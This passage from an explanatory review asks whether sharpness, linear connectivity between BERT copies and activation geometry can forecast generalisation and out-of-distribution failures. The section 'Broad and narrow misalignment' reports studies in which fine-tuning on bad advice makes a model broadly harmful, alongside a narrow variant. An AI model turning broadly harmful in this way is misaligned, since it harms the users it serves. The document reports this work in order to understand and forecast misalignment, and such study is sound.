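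The last column of the table shows the usual correction, adaptive sharpness, which limits each weight's change to a proportion of that weight's size. It gives the same value for all three pairs. Classifiers need a second correction because, once a classifier labels every training example correctly, multiplying its outputs by a constant can lower both its loss and its sharpness without changing any of its answers. Researchers can prevent this by scaling the outputs to a standard size before computing the loss.

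Even corrected measures of sharpness can rank the same networks differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied networks that multiply each input by its own pair of weights and add up the results. With suitable scaling, the average-case sharpness of such a network is the sum of the sizes of its coefficients, while its worst-case sharpness is the size of the largest one. A network with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 on both measures, and one with coefficients (½, ½, ½, ½) scores 2 on the first and ½ on the second. If only one input matters, the average-case measure gives the better network the lower score, but if all four matter equally, the worst-case measure does. A forecaster would have to know something about the right answer, such as how many inputs matter, before choosing a measure.

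Zhang, Sun and Liu propose another correction, Rényi sharpness. They take the eigenvalues of the Hessian for a single layer and divide each by the trace, which gives proportions pᵢ that add up to 1. Then

Rényi sharpness = −[1/(1 − α)] log Σ pᵢ^α

Rescaling the layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. The constant α controls how much the largest eigenvalues count. With α = 0.5, four equal eigenvalues give a sharpness of −1.39, while eigenvalues of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give −0.50, which is sharper. Four eigenvalues of 100 give the same sharpness as four of 0.01, so the measure depends on how unevenly the curvature is spread and does not depend on its total amount.

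### Sharpness and ordinary test error

Zhang, Sun and Liu found that Rényi sharpness correlated strongly with the gap between training and test loss in several kinds of image classifier. It did better than older measures, including on two collections of models for which Andriushchenko and colleagues had found that sharpness didn't work. But for each comparison, Zhang and colleagues reported the value of α that gave the highest correlation. They tuned two rival measures in a similar way, so the comparison was reasonably fair, but a forecaster has to choose α before seeing the test results. They recommend 0.5 or 1.5, which did consistently well.

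The older measures work under narrow conditions. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and compared those with a training error of at most 1%. Among networks trained with the same data augmentation, the flatter ones had lower test error. Across all the networks, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they standardised the outputs. In vision transformers it was −0.68 without standardised outputs, so sharper models tended to do better. Sharpness mainly tracked the learning rate, since higher learning rates led to flatter solutions whether or not they improved the test error.

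Fan and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found sharp solutions that generalise well. They trained some networks on all 60,000 MNIST digits and others on 60, then compared both kinds using the loss on those 60 digits. From each solution, they moved the weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far they could go before the loss reached 0.1. They combined these distances into an estimate of the volume of low-loss weights around the solution. Small differences in distance change the volume greatly. In a network with a million weights, shortening every distance by 1% divides the volume by more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰.

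The networks trained on 60 digits had much larger volumes but a test accuracy of about 68%, compared with 98% for those trained on all the digits. The better solution therefore exists on the small dataset's loss surface, but its volume is so small that training almost never reaches it. Adding data shrinks the poor solutions faster than the good one, which eventually has the largest volume.

Most sharp solutions still generalise poorly. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled digits, training also ended in small volumes, and those networks generalised poorly. SAM found larger volumes than ordinary training and slightly improved accuracy, so flatness can help when the data stay fixed. But in modular arithmetic, also with fixed data, training for 5,000 passes instead of 500 shrank the volume and greatly improved test accuracy, while the training loss hardly changed.

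A measure can also change a great deal when the model's performance doesn't. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained an image classifier with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 barely changed the test error, but on small training sets it raised the path norm, a measure based on the sizes of the weights, from around 0.1 to at least 100,000.

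Most of the measures they tested depend on the size of the weights as well as sharpness. One combines weight size with how much random noise the weights tolerate, and it was less sensitive to training settings. But it gave almost the same values for MNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn. They recommend that anyone proposing a new measure vary the optimiser and learning rate, compare easy and hard datasets, and check that the measure stops changing once the model fits its training data.

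Their preferred alternative estimates the probability that random weights would produce a function that fits the training data. This estimate tracked the difficulty of the datasets well, and it is close to what Skalse recommended studying. But it depends only on the architecture and the data, so it is the same for every copy of a model trained on the same examples. A forecaster couldn't use it to predict which of two copies of BERT will fail on swapped subjects and objects.

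### Sharpness and OOD behaviour

The shifted-surface argument is weaker for OOD inputs, because new kinds of input can change the loss surface completely. In the thermometer model, every solution on the line a + b = 1 has the same Hessian, so they all have the same largest eigenvalue and trace. Worst-case adaptive sharpness is also the same for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). Average-case adaptive sharpness is lower for (½, ½), which averages the readings, but it is equal for (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose outputs differ the most.

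Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on three collections of models that other researchers had trained. The new inputs for the image models were artworks, sketches and unusually difficult photographs of familiar objects.

| Models | Correlation between sharpness and error on new inputs |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures | Consistently negative |
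| 50 of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT | No higher than 0.04 |

A negative correlation means the sharper models made fewer errors. For CLIP, the researchers think the learning rate explains this. A low learning rate leaves the model in a sharper solution, but it also preserves more of what the model learned from its large pretraining dataset, which helps on unfamiliar pictures. For the BERT copies, sharpness was almost no help in predicting error, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

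Later studies have been more favourable to training for flatness. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) compares eight versions of SAM and reports that SAM can improve accuracy on new kinds of data, and that the best versions improve it further. It also derives an upper limit on OOD error that depends on sharpness. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports much better OOD accuracy with SAM than with ordinary gradient descent. SAM roughly halved the mismatch between the models' confidence and their accuracy.

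These results don't overturn the 2023 findings. SAM changes the whole course of training, so it could improve a model even if sharpness is a poor way to rank finished ones. Developers who want fewer errors on unusual inputs have some reason to try SAM, but forecasters still have little reason to measure sharpness to predict which of two trained models will misbehave.

### Separate basins for separate strategies

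The location of a solution can be more informative than its sharpness. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied the 100 copies of BERT by drawing straight lines between their weights. For models A and B, they measured the loss at points along

w = tA + (1 − t)B, with t between 0 and 1

If the loss rises well above its values at the two ends, there is a barrier between the models. The researchers looked for the largest barrier on any part of each line, then grouped the models so that barriers were low within a group and high between groups. The grouping used only the loss on ordinary data.

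| | Larger group (88 models) | Smaller group (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on ordinary test pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy on pairs that share words but not meaning | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The second row includes the pairs that swap subject and object. Models in the smaller group mostly treated sentences with the same words as having the same meaning. Models in the larger group relied more on grammar, although they were still wrong more often than right. The best model in the smaller group got only about 16% of these pairs right. Sharpness predicted the scores much less well than group membership did.

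Models with a barrier between them don't always behave differently. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but halfway between them both weights are zero and the loss rises from 0 to 1. Conversely, the thermometer models (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no barrier between them, yet they disagree when a thermometer breaks. Juneja and colleagues searched for rearrangements of BERT's internal units that would remove the barriers and found none. But they did connect the two groups by curved paths of nearly constant loss, and models along those paths did badly on the sentence pairs.

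The pattern also varied between tasks and models. On duplicate-question detection, the two groups scored 43.6% and 42.4% on reworded pairs, and differed more clearly on ordinary pairs. Only 1 of 48 models trained to judge grammar fell outside the main group, and it did better than the rest on new sentences. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, formed no clear groups.

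The BERT result explains behaviour after the fact, because the researchers grouped finished models and compared the groups with the same models' scores. To forecast the behaviour of a single new model, someone could test a few models from each group on the unusual sentence pairs, train a new copy, and measure its barriers to those models. If the new copy had a low barrier only to the smaller group, they would predict that it ignores word order. The forecast would still depend on OOD results from earlier models to establish what each group does.

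Such a forecast might be possible before training ends. On the duplicate-question task, Juneja and colleagues found that as training continued, models near the edge of the weaker group sometimes moved to the other group, while those near its centre became more firmly part of it. Measuring the barriers for all pairs of 100 models took 114 GPU hours, compared with about 500 to train the models on that task.

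### Broad and narrow misalignment

Deleting bad advice from the training data can change how much emergent misalignment a model develops, but it doesn't explain why the harm spreads. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied that question in 2025 and again in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They compared a model that had become broadly harmful with one that had learned to give bad advice only on the subject of its fine-tuning data.

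Ordinary fine-tuning produced the broad solution. To get the narrow one, the researchers added a KL divergence penalty for changing the model's outputs on other subjects. The model could then learn the bad advice without becoming broadly harmful, which shows that training can reach the narrow solution.

The broad solution was more efficient, because it achieved a lower loss on the bad advice for the same size of change to the model. It was also more stable, since disturbing it raised the loss less. The rescaling objection probably matters less here than usual, because both solutions start from the same pretrained weights and stay fairly close to them.

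Efficiency could explain why training leads to the broad solution. Gradient descent starts at the pretrained weights and tends to reach solutions that need only a small change to them, just as training the thermometer model ends at the point on the line of solutions nearest to where it started.

This too explains a result that was already known, and someone has to train both solutions before comparing them. A forecaster could test the explanation on new data by comparing the two solutions' efficiency and stability, then predicting whether ordinary fine-tuning will spread the harm. The open models that didn't become consistently misaligned in earlier experiments would make a good test. If the explanation is right, the broad solution should have a smaller advantage in those models, or none.

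### Forecasting from activations instead of weights

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, came closer to a real forecast by measuring the shape of a model's activations. When an image classifier processes many pictures of dogs, its activations form a cloud of points, with another cloud for cats. The researchers measured how easily a flat boundary can separate such clouds, using the number of dimensions needed to keep them apart:

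N = P × D / [Ψ(1 + 1/R²)]

P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension of the clouds and R is their effective radius. Ψ, called utility, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the model has compressed the clouds more than necessary. With two classes, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, reducing D from 10 to 8 lowers N from 11.1 to 8.9. The familiar classes become easier to separate, but the model may have discarded features that would help with new classes.

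The researchers first trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with different settings. All the networks labelled more than 99% of the training images correctly. To test each network on new classes, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on its activations. Networks with low D and Ψ on familiar images did worse on the new classes, while ordinary test accuracy predicted performance there only weakly and inconsistently. The 2025 conference paper *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry* reports the same link between compressed clouds and poor results on new classes.

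The researchers then applied this pattern to 20 published ImageNet architectures, each available with older and newer weights. The newer weights always had better ImageNet accuracy. For each architecture, the researchers predicted that the weights with higher D and Ψ would do better on nine other image datasets, and made no prediction if the two measures disagreed. They report predictions for 14 architectures, which makes 126 comparisons across the nine datasets.

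| Way of choosing the weights | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Higher D and Ψ | 92 of 126 (73%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy | 40 of 126 (32%) |
| Always the older weights | 85 of 126 (67%) |

Chou and colleagues give 37% for ImageNet accuracy, which matches a count over all 20 architectures. The last two rows of the table come from counting the results they list for the same 14 architectures. They don't report results for the rule of always choosing the older weights, which does nearly as well as their method. The rule would have been hard to justify in advance, but its success means that the 126 comparisons provide much less evidence than 126 independent ones would. For one architecture, the activation measures favoured the newer weights and were right on eight of the nine datasets. For the largest vision transformer, they were right on only one dataset.

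Unlike the work on basins and misalignment, this study found a pattern in one set of models and used it to make predictions about another. But the pattern predicts how useful a model's activations will be to a newly trained classifier, not how the original model will respond to an unfamiliar picture. When the researchers tested the original networks on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images, the pattern did not hold, and ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.
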